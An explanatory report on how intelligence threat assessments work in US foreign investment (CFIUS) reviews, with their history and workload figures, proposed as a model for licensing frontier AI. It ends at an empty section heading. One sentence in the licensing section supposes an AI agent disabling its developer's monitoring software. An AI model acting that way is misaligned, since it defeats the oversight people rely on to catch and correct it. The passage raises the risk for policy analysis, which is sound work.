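# Intelligence threat assessments in US foreign investment reviews as a model for licensing frontier AI

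## Investment reviews, intelligence analysis and AI licensing

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and some purchases of land, for risks to national security. For each deal the committee has legal power to review (a "covered transaction"), the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) must give it an analysis of the threat the deal poses or, in certain cases, a shorter summary. The DNI works to a deadline and has no vote on the outcome. Officials who had to license the most capable AI models would need similar analysis, because intelligence agencies hold much of the information they would want about hostile states, criminals and terrorists.

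### What CFIUS decides

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee. Its other voting members are the heads of the State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee can review any merger or takeover that could put an American business under foreign control. It can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

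Filing is voluntary in most cases, but the parties have good reason to file. A deal the committee has cleared is largely safe from later challenge, while an unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely. A full filing, or notice, starts a review of up to 45 days, and an investigation of another 45 may follow. The committee responds to a short filing, or declaration, within 30 days.

The committee can clear the deal, attach conditions that reduce the risk (which officials call mitigation), or refer the deal to the President, who alone can forbid it and has 15 days to decide. Presidents have blocked only 11 deals since 1990, and two of those orders never took effect. In 2025 the committee handled 207 notices and 140 declarations. It imposed conditions on 25 of the notices, and in seven cases the parties gave up the deal because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused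 its terms. Most of the committee's influence comes through these conditions and abandoned deals, before any referral to the President.

### The Director of National Intelligence

The DNI heads the US intelligence community, the 18 organizations that collect and analyze intelligence for the federal government. They range from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to the small intelligence branch of the Coast Guard. Congress created the post in 2004 on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before then, one official ran the CIA, managed the other agencies and advised the President on intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024).

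The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes its core mission on its website as "intelligence integration". In practice, the director (DNI) does not run a spy agency but can tell the agencies what to collect and analyze, and can combine their answers. That power matters for investment reviews because one agency may know a buyer's finances, another its owners and a third its dealings with a foreign army, and somebody has to ask them all the same question. Jay Clayton has held the post since August 2026, when he took over from the acting director, Bill Pulte (Addington, *Jay Clayton Sworn in as Director of National Intelligence*, 2026).

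The DNI is an unusual member of CFIUS. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the director receives every notice but "shall serve no policy role on the Committee" beyond providing analysis.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before CFIUS can impose a condition, suspend a deal or send it to the President, it must carry out a risk analysis based on credible evidence. The analysis must cover threat, vulnerability and consequences, which section 800.102 of the committee's regulations defines. Threat is "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to do something that impairs US national security. Vulnerability is how far "the nature of the U.S. business presents susceptibility to impairment of national security". Consequences are "the potential effects on national security that could reasonably result" if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability.

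So threat concerns an actor, usually the buyer, while vulnerability concerns the American company. The law firm Freshfields notes in *ODNI Releases 2025 Threat Assessment* (2025) that the intelligence agencies may instead look at a third party. One plausible example is a government with leverage over the buyer.

In a hypothetical deal, a foreign engineering group offers to buy Marrow Bay Acoustics, a forty-person company in Rhode Island whose sensors detect faults in the pumps of US Navy submarines. The intelligence agencies examining the group might find that its largest shareholder is a fund controlled by its home government, that it once handed over designs from an earlier acquisition when that government asked, and that its engineers are good enough to copy what it buys. They might also report that they do not know who picks the group's directors. All of this goes into the threat assessment,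 which the DNI delivers to the committee.

The committee must work out whether the sensors matter, using the company's filings and help from Navy engineers and other agencies. To assess vulnerability, it asks whether the new owner's staff could open the server that holds the designs and whether anyone else makes such a sensor. It also considers the consequences. A rival navy with the designs might learn to make its own submarines quieter, or it might only save some money on maintenance. If the new owner stopped deliveries, some American submarines would stay in port, and the committee would want to know how many and for how long.

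If the buyer were instead a family firm from an allied country with a clean record, the threat would be smaller, even though the sensors were the same. If the original buyer bid for a chain of garden centers, the threat would be as large as before, but the buyer would have almost nothing to exploit. The exception would be a garden center overlooking a site such as a submarine base, because proximity to such sites is a separate category of risk.

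That category, "proximity concerns", is one of eight in a risk matrix that CFIUS staff published in July 2026. The matrix splits each category into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Marrow Bay would also come under at least two other categories, technology transfer and supply assurance. Going by the staff's sample conditions, the committee might still approve the sale if the new owner agreed to keep its own people away from the designs, admit an outside auditor, and continue supplying the Navy for a fixed period. The government must be able to verify that the owner keeps to whatever terms are set.

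Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2000.25* (2021), the threat assessment proceeds in parallel with the work on vulnerability and consequence, but separately from it. ODNI includes intelligence staff's views on a company's weak points in the assessment only where they help to show what a threat actor may intend to exploit. The instruction also limits the department's risk analysis to dangers that arise "because, and only because, of the transaction". If the engineering group could already buy an equally good sensor elsewhere, its purchase of Marrow Bay would add little to the risk of technology transfer, however hostile the group might be.

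### Keeping analysis apart from policy

The DNI's assessment of the Marrow Bay deal would contain no recommendation. An analyst can judge it very likely that the group would pass the designs to its government. But whether to block the sale, impose terms or accept the risk also depends on jobs in Rhode Island, relations with the buyer's country and how open the United States wants to be to foreign investment. Intelligence analysts have no special knowledge of how to weigh these factors and no authority to do so.

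ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) turns this division into working rules. Analysts must distinguish evidence from assumptions, explain how uncertain they are and why, consider rival explanations and point out gaps in what they know. They must not let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments. Probability terms have fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The table of these terms may be the most revealing part for an outsider, because it gives readers something definite to weigh and makes it harder for analysts to push a decision with alarming but vague language.

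The main reason for the separation is that people who want an outcome tend to read the evidence in its favor. The political scientist Betts (2025) adds in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that intelligence is often valuable because it tells leaders what they do not want to hear, which can save them from acting on a mistake. Analysts already committed to the leaders' policy would find it hard to do that.

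How much distance intelligence analysts should keep from policymakers is an old argument. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee draws on long experience as a CIA analyst and later on the White House's National Security Council staff to describe the two positions. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep away from policymakers to stay objective. Decades later, Robert Gates warned that policymakers would not read analysis that ignored the questions in front of them. The arrangement at CFIUS looks like a reasonable compromise. The DNI answers a question that the committee faces about a named company, in time to be useful, but takes no part in the vote. The DNI still has an important role, since Freshfields writes that the intelligence agencies' assessment "sets the table for all CFIUS decisions".

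The separation can also fail. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Curlee writes, a Pentagon office pushed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels, and claims about Iraqi weapons reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts that answers to the DNI, concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States. The finding undercut the administration's legal case for deporting Venezuelan migrants. According to Just Security, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS" (the President). They softened the language but kept the judgment. Gabbard then fired the council's acting chair and his deputy.

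Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicization of intelligence, and the administration accuses earlier officials of slanting intelligence against Donald Trump. Curlee, a committed critic of the administration, grants that an official review of a contested assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found real faults in how analysts had produced it. Betts describes accusations from both parties and thinks the administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by intelligence staff.

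The episode exposes a weakness in investment reviews. The law requires CFIUS to run its process so that the DNI's analysis can be independent and objective. This protects the director from pressure by the committee, but it does much less to protect analysts from pressure by the director's own office. An AI licensing system that copied this arrangement would have the same weakness.

### What an AI license would be

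A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A license here means government permission that a developer must hold before training or releasing such a model. Officials could grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as tighter security around the model or identity checks for customers who want its most dangerous capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409, US agencies already review some models before release.

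Licensing frontier AI would differ from investment review in two important ways. Most foreign investors may close a deal without asking CFIUS, though CFIUS may intervene later, whereas a developer that needed a license would have to wait for approval. A CFIUS case also begins with a named foreign buyer whom the intelligence agencies can look up. An application to release a model may involve no foreign party, so somebody would have to decide whose intent and capability to assess, based on which danger the license is meant to reduce.

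One danger is that a hostile state steals the model or uses it against the United States. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a spy who copies them has the model. The CFIUS scheme fits this case with little change. The state is an actor with intentions and abilities, and an intelligence agency may know that it has already tried to break into the developer's network. The developer's security takes the place of Marrow Bay's server. The consequence is whatever the state could do with the stolen model.

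Misuse by criminals or terrorists fits less well. These people have intentions too, but there may be thousands of them, and the government may not know their names. Some will be Americans, and so fall outside a definition of threat that refers to a "foreign person". Releasing a model can also change the threat. A group that wants to build a weapon but lacks the skill is a small threat today, and could become a large one if the model supplied the skill. An intelligence analyst could describe what the group wants and what it can do now, but would need results from technical tests of the model to estimate what the group could do with it.

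The last danger is harmful behavior by the model itself, such as an AI agent disabling the software its developer uses to monitor it. This involves no outside actor, and the evidence comes from experiments and the developer's own records. Intelligence agencies focus on foreign governments, organizations and people, so a threat assessment might not mention this danger. Officials would be badly mistaken to treat that omission as a sign that the danger is low.

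The DNI gives CFIUS an independent threat analysis by a fixed date, written by people with no say in the decision. Licensing officials might be able to get a similar analysis of who could use an AI model to cause harm. Whether they could depends partly on how well the arrangement has worked for investments, including in court, where the companies affected may want to see the secret evidence. It also depends on whether intelligence agencies know enough about AI misuse to write such an assessment.

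## 1988 to 2007: how the threat assessment became a legal duty

For most of CFIUS's history, no law required anyone to give it intelligence. President Gerald Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were buying enough American stocks and bonds to worry Congress. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The committee could study investments and advise the President, but it could not block them.

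The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 gave the President power to suspend or forbid a foreign takeover. He first had to find credible evidence that the buyer might take action that threatened national security, and conclude that other laws did not protect the country adequately. Courts could not review either finding. President Ronald Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS but kept the power to block deals.

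Presidents hardly used their power to block foreign acquisitions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviewed 1,604 acquisitions between 1988 and early March 2006, according to *Testimony of Clay Lowery, Assistant Secretary* (Lowery, 2006), which the Treasury official gave to Congress on the committee's behalf. The committee investigated 25 beyond the first 30 days. Twelve reached the President, who ordered one buyer to sell its stake.

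### Intelligence before the Dubai case

The 1988 law gave intelligence agencies no part in the reviews, and none of them was among the committee's 12 members in early 2006. The little public evidence about what the agencies gave the members in the early years is unfavorable. The Senate Banking Committee's *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2006* (2006) recounts a staff briefing in January 2005 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO's analysts described intelligence support as "problematic to secure" and told the staff that the CIA's contribution was not always timely.

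The timetable made this worse, because the first review lasted 30 days and, under the committee's guidelines, agencies were supposed to raise any concern by day 23. The Justice Department told the GAO that it needed "timely and fully-vetted input from the intelligence community" and would welcome more time to get it. A 45-day investigation would have provided that time, but the Treasury and industry disliked investigations because investors took them as a sign that the government had serious doubts about a deal. Officials often encouraged companies to withdraw and refile instead, which restarted the 30-day review.

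By 2005 the committee regularly received threat assessments of foreign buyers from the Intelligence Community Acquisition Risk Center (CARC), a unit that had moved into the office of the newly created DNI. Treasury staff tried to request these assessments early, sometimes before the companies had formally filed. The committee was therefore already receiving assessments before the law required them. In the case that led Congress to add the requirement, CARC had delivered its assessment well before the decision.

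### The Dubai Ports World review

In autumn 2005, Dubai Ports World (DP World), a port operator owned by the government of Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, set out to buy the Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company (P&O). P&O was British, but it ran terminal operations at six American seaports, so the deal went to CFIUS for review.

The companies' lawyers approached the Treasury on October 17. Treasury staff identified port security as the main issue and sent the lawyers to the Department of Homeland Security. On November 2 the Treasury asked for a CARC assessment, which arrived on December 5. The companies filed their formal notice on December 16. Homeland Security then negotiated a letter in which DP World gave assurances about port security. The committee cleared the deal on January 17, 2006, without an investigation. Lowery later stressed that the staff had spent nearly 90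 days on the deal and that every committee member had agreed.

John Negroponte, the first DNI, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that CARC, a special risk assessment unit, had rated the threat "low". "We didn't see any red flags in our inquiry," he added, according to FreightWaves' *DHS officials defend review of Dubai port operator*.

Members of Congress began to hear of the deal in late January, and many were furious. Money for the attacks of September 11, 2001 had passed through Dubai's financial system, and the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had smuggled nuclear components through the emirate. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security had known nothing about the deal, which added to the anger. On February 26 DP World offered to file again and go through a full investigation.

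The next day a Senate committee released the unclassified part of an assessment by the Coast Guard's Intelligence Coordination Center. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Deal Was Questioned* dates it to December, a month before the approval, although CBS News called it undated. Coast Guard analysts wrote that there were "many intelligence gaps" about whether either company's assets could support terrorist operations, and concluded that these gaps prevented an overall threat assessment of the merger. They did not know enough about the companies' operations, their staff or foreign governments' influence over them. They thought the gaps were so broad that there might be "potential unknown threats against a large number of potential vulnerabilities".

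The New Zealand Herald reported that the panel reviewing the deal had not received this document, but Lowery maintained that its concerns "were addressed and resolved". Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary at Homeland Security, pointed to the letter of assurances, in which he said DP World had promised to supply any information the government requested on personnel, operations and foreign influence.

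Three senators disagreed. In *Lieberman Asks Chertoff for Further Information on Intelligence Gaps in Ports Deal*, Collins, Lieberman and Coleman (2006) objected that the letter bound the company only to take "reasonable steps" to help law enforcement, and let the company judge what was reasonable. The company also promised to join security programs in which Dubai already took part. The senators seem to have the stronger argument. Even with a much firmer promise to answer questions later, the committee would not have known who influenced DP World when it cleared the deal.

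### No known threat

CARC's low rating and the Coast Guard's report of gaps could both have been honest. An analyst who finds nothing alarming in the files on a company may be looking at a harmless company or at one on which nobody has collected much. The reader of a low rating cannot tell which unless the analyst also reports how much the agencies had collected and what they had failed to find out.

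Someone deciding whether to clear a deal needs to know whether a threat assessment of "low" rests on good information or on very little. It may be sensible to approve the deal if the information is good, and otherwise to spend another 45 days investigating. A gap in the information is not evidence of danger. The Coast Guard raised no official objection to the DP World deal, and the ports might have been perfectly safe in the company's hands.

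The committee's reading of the law made this second course harder. A 1992 provision, the Byrd amendment, called for an investigation when a buyer controlled by a foreign government sought an American business and the deal "could affect" national security. Many in Congress thought this made an investigation of DP World mandatory. *Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Provision* (Jackson, 2007) recounts that officials replied that their first review had found no credible evidence of harm and so gave them no basis for going further. On that reading, the committee could close a case for lack of intelligence that an investigation might have found. This practice was well established. By March 2006, the committee had investigated five of the 92 deals involving government-controlled buyers under Presidents Clinton and Bush.

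DP World agreed to sell the American terminals before the argument was settled. In December 2006 it announced a buyer, a unit of the insurer AIG that had no experience running ports.

### Why the DNI did not get a vote

Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment in 2006. Several dealt with intelligence, and they differed over how directly to involve the DNI in the decision. One Senate bill, S. 2380, would have put the director on the committee and created an intelligence subcommittee within it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

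The Bush administration wanted the intelligence agencies to do more in the reviews without deciding the outcome. It had already begun to change the practice by May 2006, when Lowery told a House subcommittee, in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary for International Affairs Clay Lowery*, that the DNI's office now examined every deal and attended the committee's meetings. The National Intelligence Council was now responsible for assessing threats of all kinds. The director did not have a vote, and Lowery argued against giving the director one because the job was "to provide intelligence support and not to make policy judgments" on the basis of that intelligence.

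The House took a similar approach. Its 2006 bill would have required the DNI to analyze every deal, while keeping the director off the committee and ruling out any policy role. It would also have barred intelligence agencies from leading the tracking of deals that companies had withdrawn, according to the accompanying House report.

The Senate Banking Committee instead made the DNI a formal member. In its report, the committee complained that intelligence officials had been slow and hard to reach, and it expected a seat to strengthen their part in the reviews, especially the CIA's. It did not argue that these officials are good judges of foreign investment. A proposal by Senator Christopher Dodd added a 15-day deadline for the intelligence review of each deal.

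A full seat would have given the DNI power to delay deals, because CFIUS worked by consensus and a single member with unresolved concerns could send a deal to investigation. The DNI could have insisted on more time to fill gaps in the intelligence, but could also have held up a deal for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The other members would have had trouble telling which was happening.

Both chambers passed their bills in July 2006 but never reconciled them. The House tried again in 2007 with a compromise bill. The DNI would still have no seat and no policy role, but an investigation would be mandatory if the director identified "particularly complex intelligence concerns" that could threaten national security and the members had not agreed on a remedy within the first review.

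The administration opposed giving the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) the power to trigger an investigation. In *Testimony of Treasury Assistant Secretary Clay Lowery*, Lowery (2007) objected that this would move the director "beyond an advisory role to a policy function", and he preferred to keep the intelligence agencies as an independent adviser. He also complained that the bill gave the DNI at least 30 days for an analysis meant to inform a 30-day review. The House Financial Services Committee's *National Security Foreign Investment Reform and Strengthened Transparency Act of 2007* (2007) shows that members replaced the 30 days with "adequate time" but kept the DNI's power to trigger an investigation.

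Lowery's case against giving the director of national intelligence a vote is strong. A vote would have tempted the director to slant the analysis and given colleagues on the losing side a reason to distrust it. His case against letting the director trigger an investigation is weaker, because the director is better placed than anyone at the Treasury to say when more time is needed to find out who controls a company. Still, an investigation had commercial costs, and a director who could impose them would have come under pressure from both sides of any controversial deal.

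### The act of 2007

The Senate's new bill settled the matter by making the DNI a "nonvoting, ex officio" member of the committee, one who belongs by virtue of the office (Congressional Record, 2007). It dropped the House's power to trigger an investigation. On June 29, 2007, the day the Senate passed the bill, Senator Larry Craig asked whether the DNI could already order the intelligence agencies to analyze a deal's economic effects and any transfer of technology. Senator Richard Shelby confirmed that the director could. Craig then doubted that the agencies were doing much of this work (Craig, 2007, *Foreign Investment And National Security Act of 2007*).

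The House accepted the Senate's version by 370 to 45, and President George W. Bush signed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act on July 26. The act turned the authority into a duty. As it stood after the act, the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* required the DNI to "expeditiously carry out a thorough analysis" of any threat posed by any covered transaction, and to "seek and incorporate the views of all affected or appropriate intelligence agencies". If that rule had applied in 2005, the Coast Guard's doubts should have reached the committee as part of the DNI's analysis.

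The analysis was due within 20 days after the committee accepted a notice, which left members ten days of the first review to use it. CARC had taken 33 days to assess the DP World deal, but it had started well before the formal filing. The act also allowed the DNI to start early, and to add to the analysis or amend it later. If a deal went to investigation, the DNI had to ensure that the agencies kept collecting and passing on relevant information.

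Congress also changed the rules for buyers controlled by foreign governments. The committee now had to investigate these deals unless the Treasury secretary and the head of the lead agency, or their deputies, jointly determined that the deal would not impair national security. In a repeat of the Dubai case, a quiet first review would not have been enough to avoid an investigation without sign-off from officials at that level.

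The act did not require the DNI to tell the committee what the agencies had failed to find out, which is odd because the Coast Guard's document had embarrassed the administration. A thorough analysis ought to identify its own gaps, but Congress did not require this until 2018, when it also extended the deadline to 30 days.

Bush added procedural detail with Executive Order 13456 in January 2008. The order restored the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office to the committee, from which the act had removed them. It also required an agency to give the committee a written statement of the risk before proposing conditions to the companies. The statement had to cover threat, vulnerabilities and potential consequences, and the agency had to take the DNI's analysis into account when assessing the threat.

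## 2018 to 2026: what the law requires and how the assessments work

GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018) reports that covered transactions rose 55 percent between 2011 and 2016, from 111 to 172, while the number of people working on the cases at member agencies rose only 11 percent, from 82 to 91. The cases had also become harder. Officials told GAO that it took more effort to find out who ultimately owned a buyer and, in certain countries, whether a private owner or the state controlled it. Intelligence agencies can help with both questions, but the DNI then had only 20 days to deliver an analysis.

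Congress repeated the two percentages in the findings of *Review of Foreign Investment and Export Controls* (2018), the part of that year's defense bill that contains the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The act extended the committee's first review from 30 days to 45 and the DNI's deadline from 20 days to 30. It also rewrote the DNI's duties, which are now in 50 U.S.C. § 4565(b)(4).

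### The DNI's duties

The DNI's main duty is still to analyze thoroughly any threat to national security from any covered transaction, incorporating the views of the intelligence agencies concerned. Since 2018 the analysis must also identify "any recognized gaps in the collection of intelligence" relevant to it. The word "recognized" limits this duty to gaps the analysts know about. The Coast Guard's analysts knew they had little information about DP World's staff and foreign influence over the company. Under the present law, the DNI would have had to report such gaps to the committee along with any rating of "low".

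The law sets no rule for how the committee should handle a gap, and the members may clear a deal despite a large one. If they want more time, the lead agency (the member the Treasury picks to steer the case) can recommend an investigation, which goes ahead if the committee agrees.

The DNI may also send a separate assessment of how a deal would affect the intelligence agencies' own operations. For example, a foreign buyer might acquire a company that maintains equipment for the NSA, which would give the NSA, as a customer, its own interest in the deal. A separate document makes it easier for the committee to distinguish that kind of interest from the agencies' judgment of the buyer.

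The director remains a nonvoting member with no policy role. A few outside experts suggested to GAO that giving ODNI a vote would strengthen the committee's attention to security. Officials at ODNI and a few other agencies stressed that it is valuable for the threat assessment to have an impartial author, and one official warned that a vote could make people doubt that impartiality.

After a case ends, CFIUS must send the analysis to the Senate and House intelligence committees. Their members see it too late to influence the decision, but they can compare the analysis with what CFIUS did.

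### When a summary is enough

The DNI may give the committee basic threat information instead of a full analysis if the deal is a purchase or lease of real estate, if the DNI has completed a full analysis of every foreign party to the deal within the previous 12 months, or if the deal meets other criteria that the DNI and the committee have agreed on. The law does not require them to publish those criteria.

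If the foreign engineering group that wanted to buy Marrow Bay Acoustics, the hypothetical maker of submarine sensors, bid for a second American company eight months later, the DNI could send a short summary instead of a full analysis. If a new foreign partner joined the bid, the 12-month rule would apply only if the DNI had analyzed the partner as well. The 12 months run from the last full analysis, so the rule does not let the DNI rely on summaries for years when a buyer bids often.

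Reuse makes sense for facts that change slowly, such as the group's shareholders or its record with earlier purchases. It works less well for intent, because the group may have a strong interest in a new target's products even if it had no use for the last target's, and relations between two governments can collapse within weeks. The DNI can still write a full analysis in such a case, but a heavy workload would give analysts a reason to rely on the earlier one.

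Summaries also lack two safeguards, because the duties to identify gaps and to send the paper to Congress apply only to full analyses. The effect is small for real estate, where the committee handled only seven notices and seven declarations in 2025. The agreed criteria could have a much larger effect, but outsiders cannot tell how many deals they cover.

### Declarations

A declaration is generally no more than five pages long. The Congressional Research Service describes the 30-day process for declarations, like the review of a full notice, as "informed by a DNI threat analysis". The law gives the DNI 30 days from the acceptance of a notice and sets no earlier deadline for declarations, although an analysis that arrived on day 30 would be almost useless because the process would be ending.

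The analysts can work around this by starting before the committee accepts the filing, or by sending basic threat information on a buyer they have analyzed within the past year. The agreed criteria might also cover simple declarations. In 2025 an average of nearly seven days passed between a declaration's submission and its acceptance, which may have given the analysts a head start.

The committee can also decline to decide on a declaration. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, it cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and told the parties in 11 that it could not reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. The parties withdrew the other one. About a third of these short filings did not end in clearance. A full notice after a declaration would give the analysts a new 30 days, so a company with complicated ownership may save time by filing a notice from the start.

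### One case from filing to decision

Suppose that the engineering group and Marrow Bay send the committee a draft notice in January. If the companies accept that the committee has jurisdiction, its staff must comment within ten business days. In 2025 the staff took a little over five on average. The DNI may start work at this stage. The companies then submit the formal notice, and the count begins at day 0 when the committee accepts it.

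Over the next month, intelligence analysts study the buyer while Navy engineers study the sensors and the server that holds the designs. The DNI must deliver the analysis by day 30. It describes the government fund that is the group's largest shareholder, the earlier handover of designs, and the skill of the group's engineers. It also reports that no agency knows who picks the group's directors.

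The members now have 15 days until the review ends on day 45, five more than under the 2007 act. That is still little time to read the analysis, combine it with the work on vulnerability and consequence, and negotiate terms with two companies. The lead agency recommends an investigation and the committee agrees. If the fund's stake gave its government control of the group, the law would require an investigation anyway, unless senior officials determined that the deal would do no harm.

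The investigation can last another 45 days, to day 90. During that time, the DNI must ensure that the agencies keep collecting and passing on information, and may amend the analysis. If an agency learns on day 70 that a government ministry approves the choice of the group's chairman, the DNI can send a supplement. The committee then has 20 days left to decide whether an outside auditor and a ban on access to the designs would still be enough.

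If the members need longer, the Treasury secretary can add 15 days in "extraordinary circumstances", which takes the case to day 105. Only the head of the lead agency can request this, so the DNI cannot, even when the missing information is intelligence. CFIUS reported eight such extensions for notices filed in 2025.

Far more often, the companies ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the timeline at day 0. They withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices, 58 of them during an investigation, and refiled 51. In most cases the committee had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted time to consider the committee's terms. A refiled Marrow Bay notice would fall under the 12-month rule, so the DNI could rely on the earlier analysis and have the agencies use the new period to work on what they still did not know.

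If the committee refers the deal to the President, the President must decide within 15 days. That deadline falls on day 105 if the investigation used all its ordinary time, or day 120 if it was extended.

A lapse in government funding pauses every deadline up to the referral, including the DNI's. Lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 paused these deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The President's 15-day deadline is in a different subsection, which has no such pause.

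If the committee clears the sale under a mitigation agreement, the lead agency may later ask the DNI for an updated threat analysis, which the DNI must provide. The Treasury and the lead agency must periodically review the agreement's terms and drop any that the threat no longer justifies. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and had ended 23 during the year.

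An update could also reveal that a buyer has become more dangerous. But the DNI has to provide one only when asked, so a lead agency that is no longer worried about Marrow Bay might never request it.

### Who writes the assessment

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Support to the Committee on Foreign Investment* (2022), a directive released in partly redacted form, assigns the work to a unit known as the ISG. The ISG develops and coordinates a "National Security Threat Assessment" and delivers it to the committee. It works under the EFX, the part of ODNI that manages intelligence on economic security and finance. The ISG is the "single interface" between the committee and the intelligence community, so committee members should not receive rival assessments from the CIA and the FBI.

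Each intelligence agency must name officers responsible for CFIUS matters and tell the ISG who they are. The agencies contribute information and help draft the assessments. Intelligence agencies call a paper "coordinated" when the contributing agencies have seen a draft and had a chance to dispute it. ODNI also runs a database of all the assessments written for the committee, which should make a second analysis of the same buyer quicker than the first.

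The directive requires the EFX to write a strategy for collecting intelligence on foreign investment, including plans to fill gaps such as those in these papers. If a paper can't establish who picks a company's directors, for example, an agency with sources in the company's country could be asked to find out. The answer may well come too late for the current deal, but it would help if the same buyer proposed another.

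*DoD Procedures for Reviewing and Monitoring Transactions* (Instruction 2000.25, 2021) describes how the Department of Defense contributes to the reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency produces threat assessments with support from the department's other intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Separate offices for research, procurement and logistics judge the vulnerability of the American company and the consequences of losing it. An assistant secretary responsible for the defense industry combines these assessments into the department's position.

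The same department thus supplies intelligence for the DNI's assessment and votes on the deal. This is common because, of the 18 organizations in the intelligence community, only ODNI and the CIA are outside the departments that vote on the committee. If each department relied on its own analysts, a secretary who wanted a certain outcome could ask them for an assessment that supported it. A single assessment from an office without a vote makes that harder.

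Intelligence agencies also help find deals that nobody has filed. The FBI leads this work. In 2010 it started a working group, later named Project Iceberg, to look for foreign investments that might pose a counterintelligence threat. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible cases from classified reports, news stories, commercial databases and tips from the public. It looked more closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings.

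The published parts of the directive set no standard level of classification for the assessments. They refer agencies to general rules on sharing, including the use of "tearlines", passages that an agency writes at a lower classification so that more people can read them. A tearline could help a lead agency whose engineers or lawyers lack the highest clearances. If a company later sues, how much of the assessment it can obtain matters.

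CFIUS's annual report shows how little of this material becomes public. Congress asks each year whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy American companies with critical technology. For 2025 the committee replied that it could not meaningfully summarize the intelligence agencies' answer in unclassified form. But it published their judgment that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain such technology. That phrase is not in ODNI's table of standard probability terms, so readers cannot tell what percentage the analysts meant.

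The lead agency uses the DNI's assessment as the threat part of the committee's risk analysis. Any member that sees an unresolved danger must recommend a response and contribute to that analysis. If the members cannot agree, those who prefer a different response must justify it in writing. The assessment gives members a common account of the buyer, so they are left to debate how exposed the American company is and what terms would protect it.

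### Workload and timeliness

The pressure GAO described kept growing for several years after its audit and then eased. Declarations, which began in 2018, added a second stream of cases.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | none | 79 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 113 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 116 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 |

The 347 filings in 2025 averaged almost seven a week, down from more than eight in 2022. The number of separate deals was lower, because the total includes refiled notices and also declarations that later became notices. The mix of buyers may matter more to the intelligence agencies than the total. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, although refiling inflates that number. About half of all filings, 166, concerned American companies with critical technology.

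Treasury officials told GAO in 2018 that the committee almost always decided within the legal time limits, counting cases that companies withdrew and refiled to gain time. The committee still uses most of the time it has. In 2025 more than half of the notices went to investigation. The median time was 45 days for notices that closed in the first review and 91 days for those that went to investigation. The second figure can exceed the usual 90-day limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day.

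These figures cover the committee, not the DNI. The fixed deadline was supposed to end the lateness that GAO's analysts had described in 2005, but the current annual report does not include how often the DNI meets it. The law specifies the report's contents in detail, down to the average number of business days staff take to comment on a draft notice. But it does not require the report to include how many analyses the DNI wrote, how many arrived by day 30, how many deals received only basic threat information, or how often the analysts reported a gap.

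### Effect on decisions

The outcomes of reviews do not supply the missing figures. Among the notices filed in 2025, the committee cleared 15 under mitigation agreements, and presidential orders prohibited two deals. The public does not know how the DNI assessed the buyers in those cases, or in the many that the committee cleared without conditions. Strict terms might result from a hostile buyer, or from an American company so sensitive that the committee would be careful with almost any buyer.

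Even a full list of the DNI's ratings would not fully show whether the assessments change the committee's decisions. If the committee rejected every buyer with a high threat rating, it might have rejected the same buyers based on press reports alone. A better test would compare members' views of each deal just before and just after they received the assessment, but no public source makes that possible.

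The known audits do not settle the question either. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Processes in Support of Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) examined how the Pentagon determined and passed on threat information. GAO's 2018 audit covered workload and opinions on reform. Both predate the current law. The lawyers at Freshfields consider the threat analysis central to every case, but they represent the companies, which do not normally see the classified papers.

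The intelligence committees in Congress receive every full analysis after the case closes, so they could compare several years of analyses with the outcomes. By publishing only the totals, they could show how often CFIUS cleared deals despite a serious threat or a large intelligence gap, without naming a company or a source.

### Independence since 2025

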